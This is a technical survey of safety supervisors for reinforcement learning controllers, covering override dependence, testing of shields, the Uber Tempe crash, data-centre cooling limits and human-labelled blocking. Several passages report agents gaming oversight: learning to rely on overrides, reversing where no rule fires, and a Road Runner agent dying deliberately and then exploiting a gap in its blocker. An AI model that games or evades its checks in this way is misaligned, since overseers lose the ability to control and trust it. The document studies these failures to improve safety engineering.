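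The table gives the results for car following, with 12,000 training episodes and a penalty of 10. The car has to stay as close as possible to the one ahead without crashing, and lower costs are better. When several actions were permitted, the override could choose between them in different ways.

| Supervisor | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| List during training | 6,912 | not applicable |
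| Later override, random permitted action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Later override, the agent's preferred permitted action | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Later override, aiming for few interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Later override, aiming for low cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |

Even the lowest-cost override had a cost 56 per cent higher than that of the list. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without the supervisor may have learned a strategy that conflicts with it. For example, a car that has learned to follow too closely will keep triggering the brakes, and it has not been trained to drive well between interventions.

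Brorholt and colleagues did not train any agents with an override, so the gap combines the benefit of a list with the benefit of having any supervisor during training. Overrides did well in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, where they were active throughout training, so when the supervisor is active may matter more than whether it uses a list or an override. Brorholt and colleagues also did not report how the list-trained agents behaved without their list.

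### Whether agents come to depend on the supervisor

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each combination of task, algorithm, supervisor and training method, then tested each finished policy with the supervisor on and off. They counted an agent as dependent if it needed the supervisor to behave safely and succeed.

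One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the others, set in two or three dimensions, a simulated spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from another craft and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The supervisor enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres.

The table shows the results for two-dimensional docking with PPO. Here the supervisor simulated its backup controller to decide when to take over. The last column gives the number of time steps that violated the safety limits.

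| Training method | Docked, supervisor on | Docked, supervisor off | Violations per run, supervisor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No supervisor, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Override | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Override, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Override, credit to the executed action | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Agents that trained with a plain override docked in 92 per cent of runs with the supervisor on and 34 per cent with it off. Without it, their average run also fell from 483 time steps to 176. They had probably learned to fly fast and let the supervisor slow them down.

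Agents did not always become dependent on the supervisor. PPO agents trained with a plain override kept the pendulum upright as well with the supervisor off as with it on. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the same type of supervisor and a penalty for interventions succeeded 89 per cent of the time with the supervisor and 92 per cent without it. The small car-following network trained with safety rules also avoided collisions after the rules were removed. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent, and that the random seed partly determines which ones do.

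They also write that only agents that train with a supervisor can become dependent on it. Their table does not support this if a large gap between the two tests counts as dependence, because the agents in the first row had never trained with the supervisor and their success still fell from 73 to 27 per cent when tested without it. The gap shows that a policy needs the supervisor, but only a comparison with agents trained without one can show whether training caused that need.

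Agents penalized for violations did best in this task, but their penalty was much larger than the one for interventions. The penalty for breaking the speed limit was at least 0.1 points per time step, while the penalty for an intervention was 0.001. Agents with the intervention penalty still triggered about 108 interventions per run and lost 0.11 points for them. Docking earned 1 point, and the approach earned another 1.0 to 1.6. The intervention penalty may have been too small to matter. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of its size to future work.

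An agent can depend on its supervisor for safety even when its success rate is similar without it. Agents trained with a plain override from another supervisor, which used a predefined safe region, docked in 85 per cent of runs with the supervisor switched on and 83 per cent with it switched off. But with it off, they violated the safety limits in 155 of an average 230 time steps. Adding the penalty for interventions reduced this to about one time step per run.

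Crediting the executed action failed in nearly all of the PPO experiments. Even the pendulum stayed within its limits for an average of only 65 of 200 time steps once the supervisor was off. With SAC, the same method kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps, as Krasowski and colleagues would expect. The docking tasks provide little evidence about off-policy learning, because SAC agents rarely docked with any training method. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to the rewards, which were designed for PPO.

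In the more recent *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits save communication. Without the supervisor and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a quadrotor. The paper credits the supervisor both with guiding training and with providing protection that the policy can exploit afterwards. Only tests with the supervisor off would show how much of the improvement comes from better learning and how much from dependence on the supervisor.

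### When the supervisor blocks too much

The agent can learn only from actions that the supervisor lets through. Hamilton and colleagues tested a supervisor in three-dimensional docking that was meant to make the smallest correction needed for safety, but it intervened at almost every time step. PPO agents trained without the supervisor, but with a penalty for violations, docked in 80 per cent of runs when it was off and 3 per cent when it was on.

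Agents that trained under the supervisor learned nothing useful. They docked in 3 per cent of runs while it was running and in none after it was removed. All three override methods produced the same average return to four decimal places, because the supervisor controlled the craft regardless of what the agents proposed. The penalty did not help, because almost every action incurred it.

A supervisor that intervenes too early can also hinder learning, though less severely. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents usually learned better policies with supervisors that switch to a backup at the last moment than with supervisors that make small corrections near the limit. They suggest that late switching gives the agent more varied experience. But intervening later leaves less room for errors in the model or sensors, so the margin should be at least as large as the real machine requires.

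Forbidding all risk can also limit what the agent achieves. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivered a package between buildings while wind sometimes pushed it off course. The supervisor blocked an action if the risk of a crash within 20 time steps would exceed a set threshold even with the safest possible flying afterwards. With a threshold of zero, the drone took a long way round and earned a lower final reward. With thresholds of 3 or 5 per cent, it could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster than with the zero threshold or with no supervisor. Those thresholds may suit a simulator but would be high for a real drone.

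In *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024) tried adjusting the supervisor during training. Their simulated robot had to reach a series of goals among pillars and, in the two harder environments, L-shaped walls. A fixed supervisor kept the robot a minimum distance from obstacles and prevented every collision. But in the harder environments, the robot reached fewer goals with it than with any other method they tested.

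Their alternative replaces the minimum distance with weights, which a second learning agent adjusts at each step. Four weights set how strongly the robot avoids the nearest obstacle in each direction, and two set how closely it follows the first agent's commands. The second agent receives a large penalty if the robot crashes or gets stuck. Otherwise, its penalty is:

distance to the nearest obstacle × (difference between proposed and executed command)²

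If the squared difference is 0.25, for example, the penalty is 0.5 when the nearest obstacle is 2 metres away and 0.05 when it is 20 centimetres away. The second agent therefore learns to intervene near obstacles but not in open space.

Over a million training steps, the robot reached more goals than with the fixed supervisor in the harder environments. It had almost no collisions, while some methods without a supervisor had up to 200. These results come from only three random seeds per environment. When Dawood and colleagues also gave the second agent the goal's position and a reward for reaching it, collisions increased, which is a reason not to reward the supervisor for completing the task.

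The adjustable supervisor lacks the fixed minimum distance and readable rules of a hand-written one. It also changes while the first agent learns, so the argument that training will settle on a good policy no longer applies. It is simpler for an engineer to loosen the thresholds in a few planned steps, testing the policy after each one and never going below the margin that the physics requires.

### Deciding when to switch the supervisor on

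These experiments do not support one schedule for every project, but they suggest an order of work:

1. **Ask what a training accident would damage.** If the agent trains on a real machine, the supervisor has to run from the first step. The remaining steps assume a simulator.
2. **Train a reference agent without the supervisor.** Give it a penalty for violations, since this method did well in the docking experiments.
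3. **Run the reference agent under the supervisor.** If a safe and competent agent suddenly fails, the supervisor is probably too strict or faulty. Correct it before using it in training.
4. **Train another agent with the supervisor on.** Use a list of permitted actions if the algorithm accepts one, and otherwise an override with a penalty for interventions. Try several penalty sizes.
5. **Consider training in stages.** If the reference agent works well alone but loses performance under the supervisor, continue its training with the supervisor on. This may remove the conflict that Brorholt and colleagues saw, but none of these experiments tested it.

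To test whether the agent depends on the supervisor, engineers have to run the agent from the same starting states with the supervisor on and with it off. They should record task success, violations, interventions and the length of each run. On a real machine, where switching the supervisor off may be too dangerous, they can still log every action the agent proposes and count how many the supervisor rejects.

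| What the tests show | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls when the supervisor is off | The policy needs the supervisor to complete the task | Compare with the reference agent; increase the intervention penalty |
| Success stays the same, but violations rise | The policy completes the task but leaves safety to the supervisor | Increase the intervention penalty |
| Interventions at almost every step, with little success | The supervisor is too strict or faulty | Repeat step 3 |
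| Few interventions, and few violations without the supervisor | The policy is largely independent | Test rarer and more difficult situations |

An agent's dependence on the supervisor matters even if nobody plans to switch the supervisor off. The docking agents that trained with a plain override triggered 137 interventions per run. If the supervisor missed one dangerous action in 10,000, a dangerous action would get through about once every 73 runs with these agents, compared with about once every 10,000 runs with an agent that needed one intervention per run.

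Dependence varies with the random seed, so an average over several agents does not show whether a particular agent is dependent. Engineers should run these tests on the exact policy they intend to install, and repeat them whenever they retrain it or change a threshold.

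## Testing a supervisor and finding its gaps

An agent that relies on its supervisor is only as safe as the supervisor's rules, so engineers have to test the rules as well as the agent. They look for dangerous actions that the supervisor allows and safe actions that it blocks or overrides.

### How one threshold trades the two errors

Both errors can be counted exactly in a small invented example. A robot drives towards a wall along a row of floor squares. At each time step, it raises its speed by one square per step, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, and then moves the number of squares given by its new speed. Braking from its top speed of four takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares. Braking from three takes 3 squares, from two takes 1, and from one takes none. If the robot has fewer free squares than it needs to brake, it will crash whatever it does.

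The supervisor uses a headway rule, as in the car-following example. It calculates what the speed and the number of free squares would be after the proposed move, divides the squares by the speed, and brakes if the result is below a threshold. The table shows how many combinations of speed and distance the rule gets wrong.

| Required headway, in time steps | Dangerous states permitted | Safe states blocked |
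|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |

Raising the threshold removes missed hazards but adds needless interventions. A rule that compares the free squares with the braking distance would make neither error here, so it helps to check whether a rule uses the right quantity before adjusting its threshold. The table also weights every state equally, but how often the robot brakes needlessly in practice depends on which states its policy visits.

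### Safety logic written to suppress false alarms

Needless interventions can also make a machine less safe, because they give engineers a reason to weaken its rules. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software classified objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's motion around them, without a reinforcement learning agent. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the hand-written logic that governed the car's emergency braking in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

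The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, so the software held back braking for one second in every emergency. During that second, it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or the human operator took over. The operator received no alert at the start of this delay. Afterwards, the software braked up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

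In Tempe, the software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 43 mph. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. According to the police, it could brake at an average of 0.92 *g* on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. But with deceleration limited to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase limited to 5 m/s³, the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. Even without the delay, it would still have reached the point of impact at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

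The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

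After the crash, Uber removed the delay in stages, raised the limit on changes in deceleration to 20 m/s³ and left Volvo's braking switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms. However, these tests were run at no more than 25 mph, and the car in Tempe was travelling at nearly 45 mph, so the result does not show how many false alarms the delay had prevented at that speed.

### Six causes of failure

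The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction by her phone, and that Uber's weak risk assessment and weak oversight of operators were among the contributing factors. Its findings illustrate three common supervisor failures: an unlisted hazard, faulty sensing and an unsafe fallback.

Uber did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk when it designed the software. Yet it trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Comparing the operators' training material with the software's requirements would have exposed the gap.

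Sensing can be late or wrong. The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It didn't identify the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The fallback can be unsafe. Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Uber already had evidence that this fallback was unreliable, because its infrequent video checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

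A threshold can rest on a false assumption, as the 1.6-second headway rule does on a slippery road.

A change in the environment can expose a gap in the supervisor. Suppose engineers set the wall robot's threshold to 1 and always start it from rest with 13 free squares ahead. It never crashes, because reaching top speed takes ten squares and the rule blocks that speed when only three are left. In a room one square longer, the robot can reach top speed with four squares left, which the rule permits, and it hits the wall.

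Finally, the policy can learn to stay in states that the rules do not cover. Suppose the wall robot can also reverse, but its supervisor only measures the distance in front. An agent that loses points for each intervention may learn to drive backwards because no rule fires when it does. The log then contains fewer interventions even though the robot is in more danger.

### From recorded data to exhaustive checks

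The easiest test is to replay logs. Engineers run the monitor on recorded sensor data and note where it would have intervened. This works well for finding needless interventions, since most recordings show ordinary operation, but less well for finding missed hazards, since recordings contain few hazards. Logs from the 13-square room, however many engineers collect, contain none of the states that defeat the robot's rule. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Recordings also can't show what would have happened after an intervention, because the recorded machine carried on without it.

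The next test is fault injection, where engineers deliberately break part of the system. They can freeze a sensor reading, delay the brakes or have the operator ignore an alert. Suppose the wall robot's sensor reports one free square too many. With a threshold of 1.5, the rule permits top speed with only five squares left, and the robot crashes. With a threshold of 2, the robot still stops in time. So some interventions that looked needless with a perfect sensor provide a margin for a faulty one.

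Engineers choose which faults to inject, so they can miss the same hazards they missed when writing the rules. An adversarial agent searches for failures on its own. In the car-following tests by Kuutti and colleagues, the adversary drove the lead car and earned a reward of 1 divided by the headway, capped at 100. They trained three adversaries per policy in each speed range, running 2,500 episodes for each adversary. In earlier work with this method, they had found more than 11,000 collisions in learned driving controllers.

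Those tests ran with the safety rules switched off, so they tested only the policies. To test a supervisor, engineers have to leave the rules on and let the adversary choose the policy's proposed actions as well, since the supervisor should handle any policy. In the car-following example, the adversary should also choose the road's friction. Failing to find a failure is only weak evidence of safety, because the adversary may have learned a poor strategy.

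An exhaustive check removes that doubt, but only for a model of the machine. A program goes through every state and every proposal, and reports each case where the rule permits a move the machine cannot recover from. The wall robot with up to 15 free squares has 16 distances, five speeds and three actions, or 240 cases. With a threshold of 1, the program finds both dangerous states in the table and can print the moves that lead to them. It does not need the neural network, because it tries every proposal the network could make.

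The number of cases to check multiplies with each quantity added to the model. A car-following model with 100 values each for the gap, the two speeds and the friction has 100 million states. The check also misses anything the model leaves out. If the model has no reverse gear, the check will not catch a robot that learns to drive backwards.

### What 120 runs without a collision show

When the model is too large to check completely, engineers have to rely on samples. Three of the networks trained by Kuutti and colleagues completed 120 test runs without a collision. If the runs are independent and the collision rate is *p* per run, the formula from the first section gives the chance of passing all 120 as (1 − *p*)¹²⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 2.5 per cent, so the test rules out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. Each run lasted five minutes, so a policy with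 a 2.5 per cent collision rate would crash about once every 3.3 hours.

The bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. It is much weaker for conditions that rarely occurred.

| Condition | Times sampled | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| All test conditions | 120 runs | 2.5% per run |
| Friction coefficient below 0.5 | about 20 runs | 14% per run |
| Lead car brakes hard | about 10 times | 26% per occurrence |
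| Stationary queue ahead | never | 100% |

The second row assumes that the random friction values were spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.0. The third row comes from ten hours of driving in which the lead car braked hard about once an hour. A policy that crashed in one in ten emergency stops, and at no other time, would have had about a 35 per cent chance of passing the whole test.

These runs had the safety rules switched off, so they provide no bound for the supervisor. A test of the supervisor has to count the occasions when a rule was needed, because hours of easy driving provide little evidence about it. Overrides in consecutive time steps count as one incident.

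The calculation also assumes that nobody used the results to adjust the system. If one of the 120 runs ends in a collision, the upper bound rises to about 3.9 per cent. If an engineer then changes a threshold until that run passes, the same 120 runs no longer provide independent evidence, and the bound has to be calculated from new runs.

### Hand-written rules for Atari games

Video games allow more thorough tests than cars, because a program can save the exact state of a game and try different continuations from there. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote safety properties for Atari games by hand and checked trained agents against them. The results below come from the full version of the paper, which covers 43 properties, 31 games (30 according to one passage) and seven agents. A shorter conference version has 42 properties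 and six agents.

One property forbids overheating the gun in *Assault*, and another forbids stepping out of bounds in *Double Dunk*. For each property, a small program uses the number of lives, the score or the pixels on the screen to label every state as safe or unsafe. The pixel-based programs took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

Each agent played from 30 starting states, created by letting the game run for 0 to 29 steps before the agent took over. The games and agents were otherwise deterministic, so one run from each starting state covered everything that could happen from there. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe.

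This happened in 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property, or 24 per cent. Every agent violated 24 of the 43 properties, and only four properties held for all agents. Agents with higher scores tended to have more safe runs (a correlation of 0.69), but training for reward did not make them reliably safe.

The number of violations does not measure danger, because the properties vary greatly in difficulty. One requires a strike on every throw in *Bowling*, which most people could not manage. Giacobbe and colleagues call their choice of properties highly subjective. The overheating result is more informative because all seven agents violated the rule, even though an agent can avoid overheating by pausing its fire.

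The researchers then added a supervisor that, before each action, runs the game five steps ahead and selects the agent's most preferred action that has at least one safe continuation. They tested it in detail on two agents, named DQN and IQN after their training algorithms. With the supervisor, both agents satisfied all the "shallow" properties without retraining. A property is shallow if an agent can always avoid violating it by acting correctly in the ten frames before a violation would occur.

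The supervisor did not help with many other properties. DQN still violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and IQN violated 21. In *Bowling*, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw, so the supervisor would have to look hundreds of steps ahead. With 18 possible actions per step, there are up to 1.9 million sequences of five steps, and each further step multiplies that number by 18. The program usually finds a safe sequence long before trying them all, but this is not guaranteed near a hazard.

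If no safe sequence exists within five steps, the supervisor carries out the agent's original choice. That is harmless in a game, but on a physical machine the designer should choose a fallback that limits the damage.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) extends the lookahead by training networks to estimate the danger beyond the simulated steps. It also replaces the game emulator with a learned model and uses a separately trained backup policy. Engineers can use this approach without an exact simulator, but the supervisor then depends on predictions that may be wrong.

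### Checking learned safety conditions while the machine runs

Tests before installation cannot detect later changes, so recent research continues the checks during operation, mainly for safety conditions learned by a neural network rather than written by a person.

One such condition is a barrier certificate, a function that gives each state a number. The number must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every forbidden state, and must have an expected value that doesn't rise from one time step to the next. If these requirements hold everywhere, the number at the starting state is an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state. A starting value of 0.05, for example, means a risk of at most 5 per cent. If a network learned the function from limited data, the function may break the requirements in states outside that data.

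*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) describes monitors that detect such violations or predict how soon one may occur, and a way to retrain the policy and the certificate on the recorded cases. In its ship-navigation test, the policy was already safe almost all the time, but the learned certificate met its conditions less often. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes how to verify a certificate during operation without access to the controller.

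When a machine's motion is partly random, a barrier value can rise by chance even if the certificate is valid. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, therefore accumulate evidence in a score that starts at 1. At each time step, the monitor updates it:

new score = old score × (1 + weight × change in barrier value)

The monitor sets the weight before each step, based on recent changes. If the certificate is valid, the expected score does not grow, and the probability that the score reaches the alarm threshold of 10 during a run, causing a false alarm, is at most 10 per cent. Gathering enough evidence to raise an alarm takes time. For example, if the barrier value rises by 0.01 at every step and the weight is 10, the score grows by 10 per cent per step and takes 25 steps to reach the threshold.

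The researchers tested this on a robot arm whose learned policy turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They injected six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 180 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. In 180 runs with faults, they compared three alarm thresholds that start at different levels but all end at 10. The starting thresholds and false-alarm limits in the table follow from their formulas.

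| Alarm setting | Threshold at the start | Limit on false alarms | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic stop | none | none | 46.1% |
| Patient | 546 | 10% | 36.1% |
| Constant | 10 | 10% | 22.2% |
| Impatient | 3.7 | 27% | 10.6% |

The impatient setting prevented more unsafe runs than any other setting, but it has the weakest guarantee against false alarms. It raised none in runs without a fault. It stopped 137 of the 180 faulty runs, although only 83 had left the workspace without the automatic stop, so at least 54 of the stopped runs would probably have stayed inside. The stops reduced the number of completed tasks only from 12 to 10, because the faults had already ruined most attempts.

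An alarm about the certificate does not always mean danger. In another test, Cao and colleagues started with a valid certificate, then after 100 steps added a disturbance to the simulated system that invalidated the certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs, but the system never entered a forbidden state. The alarms correctly indicated a problem with the certificate, but stopping the system would have been unnecessary. An engineer might use such an alarm to slow the system down or schedule a review.

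Some failures were also too fast for the monitor. With certain faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the score reached the threshold. A hand-written limit on the arm's distance from the edge can trigger after a single reading, so a machine with a statistical monitor still needs a direct check like this.

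## The work of building and maintaining one

Published accounts of safety supervisors usually give the number of rules but rarely the hours or number of people the work took. The fullest account from real equipment is about cooling large buildings. Experiments in video games and a driving simulator provide some figures for human labour and for the growth of a rule set.

### Limits for a cooling plant

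In 2016, Google and the AI company DeepMind built software that recommended settings for cooling data centres, and operators applied them by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision, so the companies let the software control the cooling directly.

The software chose new settings every five minutes and discarded any that broke constraints written by the operators. It ran in the cloud, and the on-site control system checked the chosen settings against its own constraints. If the plant broke a constraint anyway, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could return to the ordinary on-site rules at any time. Google also kept the permitted operating range narrow, giving up some energy savings for reliability. Gamble and Gao list eight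 safety mechanisms but do not say how many constraints the operators wrote or how long it took.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give more detail about two later sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each had a chiller plant, which cools water to cool the air. A rule-based controller from the equipment company Trane normally ran the plant. For three months at each site, this controller alternated daily with a reinforcement learning agent that chose 12 settings, such as the number of chillers running and their water temperatures. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy than the controller on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building.

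The researchers drew up the agent's limits with Trane and the facility managers. There were 59 limits on commands, such as "this chiller's temperature setting must not exceed 42°F". The agent could always obey these because it only considered commands that met them.

Another 24 limits applied to measurements, such as "this water temperature must not exceed 45°F". Whether a command meets such a limit depends on the weather and the building as well as the command, so the agent had to predict the result. Ten neural networks each predicted the highest temperature over the next 15 minutes, and the agent rejected a command unless

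average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

For example, if the networks' predictions average 44.2°F with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the sum is 44.7°F and the command passes. If the predictions vary more and the standard deviation is 1.0°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the agent rejects the command. Although people wrote the limit, the monitor was learned, so a bad prediction could still let a violation through. In one experiment, the agent stayed within the measurement limits about as often as Trane's controller did.

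As at Google, a second check took place on site. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it to the equipment.

Trane's controller was also the fallback, taking over automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce a command. The researchers and Trane could switch the agent off if they were uncomfortable with its choices, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. The paper does not report how often the controller took over or how often the agent was switched off.

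### When the limits left no permitted command

Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every constraint in advance. Some constraints were also complicated. One capped a water temperature using nested minimums and maximums of six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the managers.

At some time steps, the limits on the agent ruled out every command, as the red-light and railway-crossing rules could for a car. In a hypothetical example, a temperature setting is at 46°F when a 44°F cap takes effect. If another rule limits changes to 1°F per step, no setting satisfies both rules.

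Luo and colleagues traced such failures to the conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them. They found other problems by comparing the agent's choices with those of Trane's controller, which sometimes took useful actions that the agent's limits prohibited. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, so the team relaxed these too.

A person reading the list of rules can easily miss conflicts between them. The 59 limits on commands form 1,711 pairs, and a conflict can involve three or more rules. Many pairs need no attention because they concern unrelated equipment. A program could find some conflicts before installation by searching for states in which no command is permitted.

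The team also had to write part of the controller by hand. Chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the agent's predictions covered only 15 minutes. They therefore stopped using the learned model to choose how many chillers to run and wrote rules for this instead, based on expert knowledge and past data.

Luo and colleagues call the work on the constraints "time consuming" and prone to error, but they don't say how many hours it took. The paper's 36 authors, nine of them from Trane, contributed to the project as a whole, so their number doesn't show how many people worked on the constraints.

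### What each building needed

Both sites used the same learning algorithm, but each building needed its own configuration file listing the sensors, available commands, objective and constraints. Engineers also adapted the building management system so that it could switch safely between the two controllers. They tuned Trane's controller before the comparison.

The team also had to check the sensor data at each site. At the first, they found missing readings, physically implausible values, stuck sensors and sudden jumps. Some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints. The team made a checklist of these problems, which made the checking "a lot quicker" at the second site, though they give no figure. Luo and colleagues still name the engineering work per building as an obstacle to wider use.

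Later sources discuss the energy savings more than the labour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two buildings as live experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because that would require a public primary source showing that the controller was not simply predictive. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to Google's.

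*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from using an agent trained on recorded data in a working data centre. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such percentages are not always comparable between sites. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), evidence from deployments lags behind the algorithms.

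A recent hotel system reduces the work needed at each site. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets the valves supplying chilled water to air-conditioning units. Its first version needed a separate training campaign for every site. The second learns each night from the building's own records, on a small on-site computer. A few fixed rules limit how the agent can move the valves. For example, a valve setting can change by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, whichever controller chose the previous setting. These rules are not learned, so the nightly training cannot weaken them.

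The agent currently runs in "shadow mode" on 104 units, so the system records its commands without carrying them out. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether the short list of rules is enough on a working building. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a similar process. Engineers would develop the safety rules in simulation, run the agent in shadow mode, and then let it control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Each stage adds work before the agent saves any energy.

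### Blocking actions by hand

A person can also judge actions one at a time, without writing any rules. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked each action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

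| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

The researchers chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so the person had to recognise danger but did not need to play well.

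Road Runner was harder because the agent could die in many ways and sometimes gained from dying. By losing a life at the right moment, it could repeat the first level and collect more points than it would on the second. An early Blocker prevented this until, after 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker had probably not learned to recognise danger there, and the death rate rose almost as high as it had been without oversight.

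The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to the figure in the table. They knew the correction was needed only because they were still counting deaths long after the human had stopped watching.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour for harder tasks with a simple formula:

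watching time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. One observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, so collecting them works out to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour working days.

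Labelling takes longest when the agent is already fairly safe, but it is also slow when the danger is hard to reach. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where falling off a ledge would count as a catastrophe, learning algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. They suggest calling the person only when the agent nears danger or an unfamiliar state, but the program that decides when to call must then never miss a new hazard.

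In Pong, a written rule would have taken much less work than labelling. A program that can read the paddle's position only needs to compare it with a limit and leave room for the paddle to stop. Labelling makes more sense when people can easily recognise a danger but cannot define it. Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-coding does not scale to complex settings with diverse accidents. This does not show that labelling would scale better, because their own method also did worst in the game with the most diverse accidents.

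### Adding a rule after each crash

Engineers can also start with few rules and add more as the agent makes mistakes. ShieldPPO, the method in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), adds rules without a person writing them. Whenever an action causes a catastrophe, the program stores the action and the state in a table, and the agent can never take that action in that state again.

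A table of past mistakes requires a world with a limited number of distinct states, few enough mistakes to store, and a way to tell which action caused each catastrophe. In driving, speeds and distances vary continuously, so a car almost never returns to exactly the same state. Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *A Rule-Based Shield* that, for this reason, the table gave no benefit in a driving simulator.

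PPO-RS replaces the table entries with hand-written rules. After each collision, training pauses and an expert receives a video and a record of the episode. The expert works out which action caused the crash and writes a rule against all similar mistakes. For example, after a rear-end collision, the rule might forbid the car from accelerating when that would leave it unable to stop in time if the car ahead braked.

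The expert was one of the researchers, and the paper doesn't report how many hours the work took. Five training runs on six driving scenarios needed 28 different rules in total, and each run used between 24 and 26 of them. The expert added most of the rules in the first 40,000 time steps, then about four more per run for rarer mistakes. When ten agents shared their rules, they made almost ten times fewer mistakes in total than ten agents with separate sets, so one expert's work can serve many agents.

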